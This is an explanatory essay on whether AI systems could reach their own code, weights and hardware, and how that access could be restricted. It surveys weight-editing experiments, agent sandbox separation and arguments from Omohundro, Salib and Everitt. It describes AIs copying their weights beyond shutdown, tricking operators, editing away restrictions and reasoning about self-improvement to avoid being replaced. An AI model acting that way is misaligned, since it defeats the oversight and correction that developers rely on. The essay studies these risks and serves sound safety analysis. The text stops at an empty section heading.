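# Whether a general AI system would have access to its own source code and hardware design, and how that access could be restricted

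## What it means for a system to have access to its own design

An artificial intelligence system's design consists of its programs, a very large file of numbers produced by training, and the chips that do the arithmetic. A system has access to its own design to the extent that it can find out what is in them or alter them. The question comes up mostly for general AI, meaning a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work instead of one narrow task. That work includes writing and analysing software, so a general system that could reach its own software might well be able to understand or modify it.

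A system with access to its own design might improve, copy or repair itself. As early as 1947, Alan Turing was talking about letting a machine alter its own instructions. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* by giving a model the files that hold its 27 billion learned numbers. The model's best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen before. The model also repaired a copy of itself that the researchers had deliberately damaged.

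A developer may welcome both results, but probably not copying, because the people who would switch the system off couldn't reach a copy on someone else's machine. A system that can edit its numbers to get better at maths could presumably also try to edit away a restriction. So developers will probably want to allow some kinds of access and block others, which requires being able to tell them apart.

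### The parts of a design

Most current general-purpose systems are built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. The design of such a system has six parts, which are kept in different places.

| Part | What it is | Where it usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The plan of the network: its kinds of layers, their sizes and how they connect | A short configuration file beside the weights; for unpublished models, also internal documents and researchers' heads |
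| Training code | The programs that prepare data and adjust the weights during training | Code repositories and developers' own computers |
| Serving code | The programs that load the weights onto chips and run the network | The servers that answer users |
| Weights | The numbers the network learned in training | Data-centre storage, and the chips' memory while the model runs |
| Scaffold | Ordinary software around the model that gives it instructions, memory and tools | The operator's servers or the user's computer |
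| Chips | The processors that do the arithmetic | The data centre; the blueprints stay with the chip maker, usually a different company |

"Source code" covers the human-written programs in this table: the training code, the serving code and the scaffold. Most of a language model's ability is in its weights, which RAND, the American policy research organisation, called "the core of a model's intelligence and capabilities" in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). People who ask whether an AI could read its own source code are often thinking of an older kind of program, in which the source code was almost the whole system.

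A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a developer can gather its weights on a few secured servers but can't do the same with the know-how that makes up the rest of the design. Developers keep code on their hard drives and share findings through chat and documents, and some important knowledge exists only in people's memories. A custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while another valuable technique fits in a few sentences.

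An AI system looking for its own design would, like a thief, find different parts of it in different places. If it reached the server that stores its weights, it would find the weights and perhaps some hints of the methods used to produce them. If it reached the staff's shared documents, it might find the methods but not the weights.

Even the weights are not always in one place. *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that researchers at AI labs sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expects this to become rarer. The weights of an open-weight model can be on any computer, because anyone may download them.

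### How a model uses its weights

A model runs on its weights, but this does not give it access to them. Following one question through a network shows why. The example here is Qwen3.5-27B, the model in the experiment by Fan and colleagues, because its developer, the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, publishes its dimensions.

Suppose a user asks it how many weights it has.

1. The serving code cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each one for its number in a fixed list of about 248,000.
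2. For each token, the serving code fetches a row of 5,120 numbers from the weights. This row is the starting point of the token's hidden state, the set of numbers that the network computes inside itself while it processes a text.
3. The hidden states go through 64 layers. Each layer multiplies them by tables of weights, mixes in material from earlier tokens, and adds the result back.
4. After the last layer, one more table of weights turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the list. The serving code picks a token, favouring high scores.
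5. The serving code adds that token to the text and runs the network again to get the next one.

One run from input to output is a forward pass, and an answer of 300 tokens takes roughly 300 of them.

The chips use nearly every weight in each pass, but no weight ever turns up in the text, and none travels from one layer to the next either. What travels is the outcome of the multiplication. A single number coming out of one of these tables is often the sum of 5,120 products, each of them a weight times a number from the hidden state. A later layer gets the sum. It can't work back from there to the 5,120 weights, any more than a shopper can work out the price of the milk from the total at the bottom of a receipt. (With enough different receipts the shopper could do it, but that means collecting receipts and doing algebra.)

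So if the model answers "27 billion", the figure most likely came from its training text or from instructions in the scaffold, since the model didn't count its weights. Training could still in principle leave some information about the weights inside the weights. Hidden states differ from weights because later layers receive what earlier layers computed. This gives a model a physical path for reporting on its own hidden states, whether or not any model uses it.

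A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a scaffold acts on that text. The model writes code and a request to run it, and the scaffold runs the code and adds the result to the text for the next forward pass. This code usually runs on a different computer from the one that holds the model's own files, so being able to run code does not by itself give the model access to them.

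*Scaling Managed Agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes an agent design for its model Claude that consists of a log of events, a "harness" (the scaffold's main loop, which calls Claude and passes on its requests) and a sandbox, the closed-off environment where Claude's code runs. At first all three shared one container, which put code written by Claude next to access credentials. Partly for that reason, the engineers moved the harness out. The harness now treats the sandbox as one more tool, sending it a name and an input and getting back a string of text. An agent that listed every file in such a sandbox would find the customer's project and the container's own system files, but not Claude's weights or the harness's code, which are both outside the sandbox.

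Operators choose whether to impose this separation. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-27B includes a sample agent with a tool for tidying the user's desktop folder. By default, the sample sends its requests to Alibaba's cloud, but a few commented-out lines show how to use a server on the user's own machine instead. With those lines enabled, the weights can be on the same disk as the desktop folder, and the tool's restriction to that one folder is the main barrier between the agent and its own weights.

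Fan and colleagues deliberately removed the separation, but much of it remained. Their model used a Python session on an ordinary processor to open and edit its weights as files, just as it would have with another model's weights, while the network itself ran elsewhere. The edits went into a copy, so the model doing the editing stayed unchanged throughout the session. It learned what an edit had done by requesting test runs of the edited version.

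### Knowing, reading, understanding and changing

"Access" can mean four things that are easy to confuse. A system may know facts about its design, such as the number of its layers. It may be able to open and read the design files. It may understand the design, meaning that it can explain why the parts produce the behaviour they do well enough to predict the effects of a change. And it may be able to change the design.

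A system can have any one of these with little or none of the others. A chatbot with no tools can state facts about its architecture without ever having opened the files that define it. An agent with permission to start a training run could change weights it has never read.

The gap between reading and understanding is largest for the weights, partly because there are so many of them. Qwen3.5-27B has about 27 billion, which fill 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Even if each weight took up only one token (a number like −0.0173 normally takes several), the model would need 27,000 context windows of a million tokens each to read its own weights once. Qwen3.5-27B can be extended to about a million tokens, but its ordinary window is 262,144 tokens, which raises the count to about 103,000.

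The architecture takes far less space to describe than the weights. The configuration file for Qwen3.6-27B has 140 lines, and 64 of them only name the type of each layer, in a pattern that repeats every four layers. With explanations added, the whole description would fit on a few pages. For a smaller related model with 9 billion weights, Qwen lists a 3.13-kilobyte configuration file in a 19.3-gigabyte collection, a ratio of about one to six million. A model could easily read and remember a description of its architecture, but it could not read its weights the way a person reads a book.

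An agent can write a program that goes through the files and returns a few figures, as the model in Fan and colleagues' experiment did. The files are too large to read from end to end, but their size is not much of an obstacle to searching, measuring and comparing them.

A system can copy its weights without understanding them. Transferring 54 gigabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over seven minutes. Running the copy also requires suitable hardware. According to *Qwen/Qwen3.5-27B*, a set-up guide from the makers of the widely used serving program vLLM, the full 16-bit version needs one Nvidia H200 data-centre chip or two older H100s. A version compressed to four bits per weight runs on one chip with 24 gigabytes of memory, which some gaming cards have.

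In *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012) argued that a system has to "observe, model, and understand its own internal operation" to improve its own mental capacities. They distinguished three levels of self-programming. At level one, a system puts together new programs from a fixed set of basic actions. At level two, it also invents new basic actions, and at level three, it can change the principles by which it does either. They also warned that a system able to reprogram itself has more ways to go wrong than one that can't.

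The recent experiment mostly supports them. Fan and colleagues gave smaller models of the same family the same tools and their own weights. The 9-billion-weight model could change its design but could not predict the effect, and it submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

But the success of the 27-billion-weight model complicates the argument a little. The model measured some of its hidden states, made edits where it found a difference, tested the result and kept the edits that the tests supported. This required some understanding of the network, but far less than a full account of how it works. Testing apparently made up for part of the missing understanding, so self-improvement may take less understanding than Thórisson and colleagues supposed.

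The four degrees of access call for different restrictions. Developers can try to keep facts about the design out of the training text. They can prevent reading by setting file permissions or encrypting the files, and they can withhold permission to write. No similar setting prevents understanding, so a developer who lets a capable system read its files has to assume that it may come to understand some of what is in them.

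### Being told, looking inward and studying oneself

A system can learn about itself in three ways: from its training text or instructions, by introspection, or by self-study. Self-study means examining itself as an outside observer would, by reading files, running tests or reviewing its own answers.

The routes are hard to tell apart in conversation because they can all lead to the same statement. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, because its developers trained it to say so. The model can say this without inspecting itself. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, therefore calls a report introspective only if it is accurate and meets three other conditions. The report must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different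 state would have led to a different report. That influence must run inside the network, not through text the model has already produced. The model must also register the state in some form before putting it into words, which Lindsey admits is difficult to show directly.

Being told about its design fails the test of dependence, because a system would repeat what it was told even if its actual design were different. For example, 48 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.5-27B replace the usual attention mechanism, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, with a variant that needs less computation. If a model with that design had only learned from the web that language models use ordinary attention throughout, it would confidently say so and be wrong about three quarters of its layers.

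Self-study fails the test of internality. Lindsey mentions a model that infers from its own odd replies earlier in a conversation that someone has tricked it past its restrictions. Anyone with the transcript could infer the same thing. The model in Fan and colleagues' experiment was also engaged in self-study when it requested its hidden states, because a tool returned them as data, even though they came from its own network.

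Blocking one route leaves the others open. File permissions can stop a system from studying its weights, but they can't remove what it learned in training. Introspection needs no files or tools, so permissions would not restrict it either. However, introspection as Lindsey defines it is awareness of passing internal states, not of the system's design. For example, the ability to report reliably that it was thinking about aquariums would not help a model learn how many layers it has.

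People are in much the same position. Anatomists discovered neurons by staining tissue from other people and from animals and examining it under microscopes, not by reflecting on their own thoughts. A language model's wiring, however, is already written down in full in a file that a program can open.

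## Arguments over whether a capable system can be kept from its own code

Long before language models existed, people argued about whether a machine should be able to open and change its own program. The earliest of them were not looking for a way to prevent it.

In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Turing (1947) told the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he was helping to design. It would hold its instructions in the same memory as its data, so a running program could overwrite an instruction as easily as a number. Turing wanted a machine that could learn from experience by rewriting its own instructions. He imagined one that had changed them until nobody would recognise them but still did useful calculations, like a pupil who goes beyond what the teacher taught. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) adds that a machine might help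 to write its own programs and predict the effects of changing its own structure.

On a computer of this kind, a program can access its own instructions unless a designer adds something to stop it. Modern computers have such protections, and much of the later argument is about how long they would stop a capable system.

Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, suggested in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he argued that a machine that far surpassed every person at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

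Good's machine can design a better machine without seeing its own code, just as an engineer who knows enough about engines can design a better one than her car's without opening the bonnet.

Around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, used the name "seed AI" for a program designed from the start to understand its own source code, rewrite it, and get better at rewriting it. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, surveyed the ideas that followed and knew of no working example. He listed a built-in sense for source code, comparable to human sight or hearing, among the advantages such a program might have over human programmers. He also pointed out that most of the original code would be gone after enough rounds of improvement, so it might be more accurate to say that the program builds a different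 system with the same goals.

### Omohundro's argument

The makers of a seed AI would deliberately give it access to its own code. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, asked what would happen if they refused. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improvement pushes systems of any design towards the same few tendencies, including protecting themselves and acquiring resources. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he put self-knowledge and self-improvement first among these tendencies. He called them drives, meaning that they will be present unless a designer explicitly counteracts them.

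In a talk from November 2007, Omohundro described a self-improving system as one that has a model of its own program, of the programming language, of the hardware it runs on and of the logic it reasons with. He thought that any sufficiently advanced system with a goal would come to be like this, whether or not anyone had planned it. His argument has three premises:

1. The system has a goal, and it takes whichever actions it expects to serve that goal best.
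2. Improving its own software or hardware would serve the goal, because the benefit carries over into everything it does afterwards.
3. The system is capable enough to work this out and to get past whatever is in the way.

The first two give the system a reason to change itself. They also give it a reason to study itself beforehand, since a careless edit could break it, or change its goal and leave it working against its present aims.

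In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short talk from March 2008, Omohundro argued that an intelligent system will treat barriers as "problems to solve", even if its hardware is locked up and nobody tells it how to reach its machine code (the form in which a processor runs a program). It might find a flaw in the software that confines it. If that failed, it might persuade or trick an operator into changing the code.

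Omohundro didn't expect restraints inside the system to work much better. A system designed with a strong aversion to editing its own code could still build a separate program, or hire someone outside, to do the calculations it wanted done differently. He called trying to block every such route hopeless and recommended working on the system's goals instead.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, disputes the first premise. It argues that a program's goal has meaning only inside the space the program searches. A chess program compares only chess moves, and editing its source code is not a chess move, so the program will never consider it, however well it plays. This seems right about chess programs, which were Omohundro's favourite example. It is much less reassuring about an agent that can run commands on a computer,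 because that agent's possible actions include opening and editing files.

The second premise holds only if the gain is worth the effort. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs, applied to its own code. It might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. But a system that expects even one worthwhile improvement has a reason to seek access to its code.

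The argument depends most on its third premise, for which Omohundro gives the least support. He offers only a list of tricks and the condition that the system be "truly intelligent and powerful". If that means powerful enough to defeat the lock in question, the conclusion is true by definition, and a developer can't use it to judge whether a particular system could defeat a particular lock. Intelligence also helps more against some locks than others. A clever system may well find a bug or persuade someone to give it access, but it can't read a file that isn't on any machine it can reach.

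Omohundro also doesn't account for the risk of failed attempts. A system may fail many times before it succeeds, and any failure could alert the people running it. The argument gives good grounds for expecting a capable, goal-directed system to look for a way to reach its code, but it doesn't establish that the system will succeed. That expectation is still reason enough not to rely on hiding the files.

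### Building a replacement, or changing the data

Even if a system were kept from ever seeing its own code, it could still write a new system from scratch and give it the same goal. Good's deduction allows for this, because it requires only that a system be skilled at design. If the danger is a series of ever more capable systems, it makes little difference whether each one is an edited version of the last.

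The usual reply is that rebuilding a system takes far more computation than copying it. The difference might be modest for a handwritten program, but it is large for a neural network, because the network's ability comes from training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. A network of 27 billion weights trained on ten trillion tokens would need about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. One data-centre chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about 128 years, and a thousand of them would take about 47 days. Copying a finished network of that size over a fast connection takes minutes. A developer is also much more likely to notice a thousand busy chips than a file transfer.

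Open-weight models weaken this reply. A system that can't reach its own weights could download another model's and train them further on its own answers, which it can always produce. The result might be worse than the original system, but the system would have skipped most of the 47 days.

A system can also change its behaviour without changing its code. A web browser can act as a calculator or a game, because its fixed program carries out instructions that arrive as data. Omohundro mentioned a version of this in which a system that can't or won't edit its own code builds a second layer of instructions on top and edits that. Turing noted in 1950 that a learning machine seems paradoxical, because its rules are supposed to be fixed and yet they change. He answered that only the lesser rules change, and he compared the permanent ones to the Constitution of the United States.

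A language model with a memory file can change its own behavior and abilities to a modest extent, even if its code is unchangeable. If it saves a reminder to test the programs it writes before handing them in, it will behave differently tomorrow with the same weights and scaffold. It could also gain a new ability by saving a program it has written and using it as a tool from then on.

This route has drawbacks too. An extra layer of instructions usually runs more slowly than the code underneath, and notes only work if the network can already follow them. Developers can also read the notes and delete them between sessions, an advantage they lack with weights.

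The early writers mostly imagined source code that a capable reader could follow line by line. Omohundro said his argument also applied to neural networks, but a system would gain much less from reading its weights than a seed AI would have gained from reading its program. The training code, however, is still ordinary source code. Human researchers build better models by changing that code, even though they can't read the weights, and a system with their skills could do the same.

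### When a rational agent would change itself

Omohundro made his case in words rather than mathematics. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, called arguments of this kind "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical", and offered a mathematical model. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, used mathematics to study the narrower question of when an agent that can rewrite itself at any moment would choose to do so.

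Their agent has a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. It also has a utility function, which gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores it expects, multiplying each later step by a further factor γ, a number below 1, so that the near future counts for more:

total = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

Every action consists of a move in the world and the choice of a policy or utility function for the next step. An agent that does not modify itself chooses the one it already has.

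Everitt and colleagues use the term "self-modification" broadly. It includes Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite itself only after proving that the change will help, and a Mars rover that damages its own computer by driving into a rock.

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" defines three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that time. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it expects a modified version of itself to act differently.

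The running example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug: typing a certain command instead of a move sets its utility to 1 forever. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and honest play earns 0.6 per step, so that honest play is worth 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 6 in total. Suppose also that after the edit the agent stops caring which moves it makes and earns only 0.1 per step by the original standard. To make the comparison fair, assume it makes one last good move as it makes the edit.

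| Agent | Value of leaving its goal alone | Value of the edit | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Might do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Leaves its goal alone |

The realistic agent's 1.5 consists of 0.6 for the last good move and 0.9 for all the poor ones after it.

Everitt and colleagues proved general versions of these results. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always equals 1 is optimal in every situation. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself and may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts out acting optimally makes only changes that leave it acting just as well by its original goal. Omohundro's claim that agents will protect their goals therefore holds only for agents that can foresee what an edit would do and that judge the outcome by their current goals.

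The proof is less informative about self-improvement, because the realistic agent is defined to start with the best possible policy and so has nothing to gain from becoming more capable. Real systems are far from optimal and may have a lot to gain. Everitt and colleagues simply assumed that it would be hard to keep intelligent agents from finding ways to modify themselves, which is why they looked for agents that wouldn't choose to. A serious drawback of the realistic agent is that it will resist its designers' attempts to correct it if they gave it the wrong goal.

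The safe agent in this model knows what its edits will do, which is awkward for anyone who wants to restrict access. A developer who hides a system's design from it but still lets it make changes is building something closer to the ignorant agent. The smaller model that wiped out its own accuracy in Fan and colleagues' experiment shows roughly what can happen. A system that won't understand its own design is probably safer if it can't modify itself either.

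### Salib's case that most systems would hold back

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, accepts most of the standard argument about AI risk and turns it on the AI. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, reasons that people have grounds to fear a more capable system whose goals differ from theirs. An AI thinking about creating an improved version of itself has the same grounds. (He adds that words like "fear" can be read as metaphors for how such a system would act.)

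Salib argues that an AI may not be able to avoid the problem by giving its successor the same goal, because training doesn't reliably produce the goal that the trainer wrote down. He cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded a system for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys, including those it had no use for, apparently because it had learned to value keys. An AI's real goals may also be scattered over billions of weights, where it can't find them to pass them on.

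Making an exact copy of itself is not obviously safe for an AI either. If its goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", the copy would compete with it for metal. Salib regards better hardware as a less risky kind of improvement, but thinks people would have a fair chance of noticing an AI trying to build a chip factory.

The outcome then depends on the order in which AIs gain three abilities: seeing the risk, improving themselves, and giving a successor the right goals. Salib expects them in that order because each seems harder than the one before. Most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has worked out how to give an AI the right goals. He therefore predicts that AI progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs could decide. That condition makes the prediction hard to test, because human developers keep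 improving the systems.

The best answer to Salib is probably that he shows a system would take a risk by improving itself, but not that the risk outweighs the gain. Suppose a system can achieve 100 units of its goal as it is, and an improved version would achieve 300 if it kept the goal and none if it didn't. Improvement has the higher expected value whenever the chance of keeping the goal is above one in three. If the system's developers are about to replace it, so that it can expect only 20 units by doing nothing, the chance only has to be above one in fifteen. Salib expects people to stop running obsolete models, though he treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research.

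A cautious system could also lower the risk by working on a copy. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib objects that a successor whose goals had drifted wouldn't want to revert. But the successor couldn't prevent this if the original kept control, tested the copies and deleted any that failed. The larger model in Fan and colleagues' experiment worked similarly, although it was following instructions and measuring accuracy in maths. Testing for a change of goals is much harder, and human researchers haven't mastered it.

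Even if Salib is right, his argument applies mainly to changing a design. An AI that was afraid of altering its goals by accident would have less reason to modify its weights but more reason to read them, because it would need to find out where in the weights its goals are and could hardly do that without studying them.

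## What logic and computability theory prove about self-knowledge

Omohundro imagined a system breaking through barriers to reach its own code. Some programs would never need to do this, because they contain a complete description of themselves.

### Programs that carry their own text

A program can print its own source code, but not by storing its whole text in quotation marks after a print instruction. A finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself as one of its parts. The quoted text would have to include the print instruction and another quoted copy, that copy would need a third one inside it, and so on without end.

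The way out is to store part of the text once and use it twice. One line of Python, a common programming language, is enough:

```python
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

When someone runs this line, it prints the same 41 characters.

1. Python stores the 21 characters between the quotation marks under the name s. They serve as a template.
2. The instruction at the end, print(s % s), fills in the template, using the template itself as the filling.
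3. Where the template has %r, Python inserts the whole template in quotation marks. Where it has %%, Python writes a single %.

Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. A quine does not read the file that stores it, so denying it permission to read that file would not change what it prints.

In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene proved that the trick works for much more than printing. Take any procedure Q that needs two inputs, a program's text and some other data y. By Kleene's second recursion theorem, there is a program p that does whatever Q would do with p's own text as the first input:

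p(y) = Q(p, y) for every y

If Q prints its first input, p is a quine. If Q counts the characters in its first input, p computes its own length. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses a version in which Q runs its first input for a limited number of steps, so that p simulates the beginning of its own run. The theorem holds in every general-purpose programming language, so a developer couldn't rule out such programs by removing the commands for reading files.

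But Kleene proved only that a program with its own description can be built, not that every program has one. An ordinary calculator program has no description of itself, and it still wouldn't have one if someone wrote a second program that did the same sums and also printed its own text on request.

Training a neural network doesn't involve Kleene's construction either. The template takes up more than half of the one-line program, and a network built on the same principle would need a large share of its weights to describe the rest. There is no obvious reason why training a network to predict text would produce such a description.

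The mathematician John von Neumann arrived at the same idea in the late 1940s, while thinking about reproduction. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, but living things produce offspring as complex as they are. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of spare parts. The machine has a constructor that builds whatever a tape describes, a copier that duplicates tapes, a controller, and a tape that describes these three components.

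1. The controller has the copier duplicate the tape.
2. The constructor follows one copy and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
3. The controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

The machine uses its tape twice, as instructions to follow and as a string of symbols to copy without interpreting them. The Python program uses its template in the same two ways. The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it directly.

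Von Neumann's self-copying machine has an accurate description of itself because its designer wrote one on its tape. The machine never examines its own body, and with a wrong tape it would build something else. It would be hard to build such a machine without giving it self-knowledge, because the tape it needs to reproduce is also a full account of its design.

### What outputs leave open

A system without a built-in description could try to work out its design from its own behaviour. In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore studied how much an observer can learn about a sealed machine by giving it inputs and watching the outputs.

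Two sealed boxes each have a button and a lamp. One box has two internal states, dark and lit, and each press switches between them. The other has four states arranged in a ring. Each press moves it to the next state, and its lamp is on in every second one. If both start dark, both lamps change at every press, so you can't tell the boxes apart no matter how many times you press the buttons, even though one has twice as many states.

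Any finite test leaves still more possibilities open. Another box might behave the same way for a million presses and then stay lit for good, and an observer who stopped after 999,999 presses couldn't rule that out. But if the observer knows that a box has at most four states and can reset it, a limited number of tests will show how the box will always behave, though not whether it has two states or four.

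Moore also found that testing a machine can destroy the information the tester wants. *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, a text on the University of Auckland's website, restates the theorem that for some machines, any two states can be told apart by some experiment, yet no experiment can determine which state the machine started in.

Suppose a box is in a red, green or blue state. The left button causes a flash only from blue, and it sends red and green to the same new state. The right button causes a flash only from green, and it sends red and blue to the same new state. An observer who knows the box is in one of two particular states can always find out which by pressing a suitable button. But if all three are possible and the observer presses the left button and sees no flash, the box was red or green, and nothing the observer does afterwards can reveal which.

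An observer with two copies of the box in the same state could press a different button on each and always get the answer. Making such copies is hard with a physical object but easy with software.

A digital computer with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of states, so Moore's results apply to computers running AI systems. If a model gives the same answers whether its network runs on one chip or eight, it can't determine the number of chips from those answers. It would need another source, such as a configuration file or a timing measurement.

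### Knowing which machine one is

A system could have access to its own code without being certain that the code was its own. Logicians came to this question through the British philosopher John Lucas's argument that Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that the human mind is not a machine. Gödel had proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Lucas thought that, for any given machine, a person could always see the truth of a statement that the machine couldn't prove.

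Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, an essay first published in 1967, showed that Lucas's argument assumes, without saying so, that a person who was a machine could know which machine they were. Without that assumption, the argument proves much less. Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a post to a logicians' mailing list, stated the weaker conclusion that if an idealised version of him is a particular machine, he can't prove that he is that machine, though he may have very good evidence for it.

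William Reinhardt proved a theorem about this problem in 1986, and *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2018) gives a shorter proof. The mathematician Samuel Alexander says his paper is not about artificial intelligence. He imagines asking a machine to list everything it knows about arithmetic and about its own knowledge. K(φ) means that the machine knows the statement φ, which is to say that φ is on the list.

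The machine knows the basic rules of logic and arithmetic. If it knows φ and also knows that φ implies ψ, it knows ψ. It is also factive, or truthful, which means that everything it knows is true:

K(φ) → φ

A machine that lists no statements is trivially factive, but one that lists every possible statement is not, because its list includes falsehoods such as "0 is different from 0."

Some program produces the list. If all possible programs are numbered, this one has a number, e. The machine might then have two further kinds of knowledge about itself:

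- It knows that it is truthful: K(K(φ) → φ).
- It knows which program it is: K(K(φ) ↔ program e lists φ).

Reinhardt proved that a truthful machine that lists every statement it can prove cannot prove both that e is its own program and that everything it proves is true. The proof uses a sentence G, built by Gödel's method, that is true exactly when program e never lists G.

1. Suppose G is false. Then program e lists G.
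2. The machine is program e, so it knows G.
3. Everything the machine knows is true, so G is true after all. The supposition was wrong, and G must be true.
4. The machine knows that it is program e and that it is truthful, so it can go through this reasoning itself. It therefore knows G.
5. Program e therefore lists G, which makes G false.

The contradiction disappears if the machine lacks either piece of knowledge. If it doesn't know that it is truthful, it can't complete step 3, so G stays true and off the list. Every program has a different G, so a machine that doesn't know its own number can't tell which sentence to reason about.

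A machine can know its own code or its own truthfulness without knowing the other. *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (Carlson, 2000) proved Reinhardt's conjecture that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, without knowing which code.

Alexander (2018), in *A machine that knows its own code*, builds the opposite case, a truthful machine that knows exactly which code it has but not that it is truthful. For every number e, he writes down a set of axioms that includes the claim "I am program e". A program can list everything that follows from these axioms, but that program usually isn't number e, so the claim is false. By Kleene's theorem, there is at least one e for which program e produces this list, which makes the claim true. Alexander shows that everything else on the list is also true, though the machine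 can't know this.

The restriction applies only to self-knowledge. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) extends the results to families of theories that describe one another. Each theory can contain the exact code of all the others and assert the truth of those below it in a suitable ranking. One machine can therefore know both another's code and its truthfulness.

These results would not stop a system from reading or using its own code, so a developer can't rely on Reinhardt's theorem to keep a system ignorant of its design. A system in the position of Carlson's machine could still find a copy of its program, run tests, and become very confident that the program was its own. It would lack only a proof, and programmers fix bugs every day without proving which program is running.

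### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that relies on proofs about its own code. Its initial software has two parts: a problem solver, which acts in the world and collects rewards, and a proof searcher, which looks for changes worth making to any part of the software, including itself.

The searcher starts from axioms that describe the whole system. Hardware axioms specify how each step of the processor changes the memory. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the instruction pointer, the number that marks the processor's place in the program, goes up by one at each step unless a particular bit triggers a jump. Other axioms give the initial contents of the memory bit by bit, for instance that bits 7 to 9 were 010. The rest cover the environment, the rewards and costs, the goal, and the rules of arithmetic and probability.

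These axioms are part of the software they describe, which might seem circular. Schmidhuber answers that software can include a program that prints that software, as a quine does.

The machine runs as follows:

1. The searcher generates a candidate rewrite along with attempts at a proof.
2. It looks for a proof that switching to the rewrite now has a higher expected value than carrying on with the present software.
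3. If it finds one in time, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware. Otherwise the search continues.

Keeping the present software includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. A switch that passes the test is therefore better than waiting for any alternative the searcher might find, which is why Schmidhuber calls the switch globally optimal. His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent and that the goal can be written as a formula.

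The guarantee doesn't help with changes that the machine can't prove are improvements. It might be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth a moment's work. But nobody knows how to prove that an edit to a large neural network will make it better at unfamiliar problems, so a Gödel machine with such a network inside would probably leave the weights unchanged. Later systems that borrow the name, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, use test scores instead of proofs.

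The machine can also read its own memory as it runs and use what it finds in a proof. This is difficult because the instruction pointer changes while the program that reads it is running. Schmidhuber therefore has the machine first check whether reading a part of its memory would change the result. If it would, the machine does not read that part, though it can sometimes deduce the value by analysing the code. Schmidhuber compares this limit to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and the Auckland text makes the same comparison for Moore's theorem.

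A Gödel machine has its exact code, so Reinhardt's theorem applies if we treat the machine's knowledge as the statements it can prove. The theorem implies that if the machine proves only true statements, it can't prove that everything it proves is true. Schmidhuber can assume that the axioms are consistent, but the machine can't prove their consistency from those axioms.

The machine gets most of its self-knowledge from its designer, so restricting that knowledge would be fairly easy. Without the hardware axioms, the machine couldn't prove what any rewrite would do, so it would never make one. A system that learns from tests, like the model in Fan and colleagues' experiment, is harder to stop this way because it needs no axioms.

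### A proposed threshold for self-improvement

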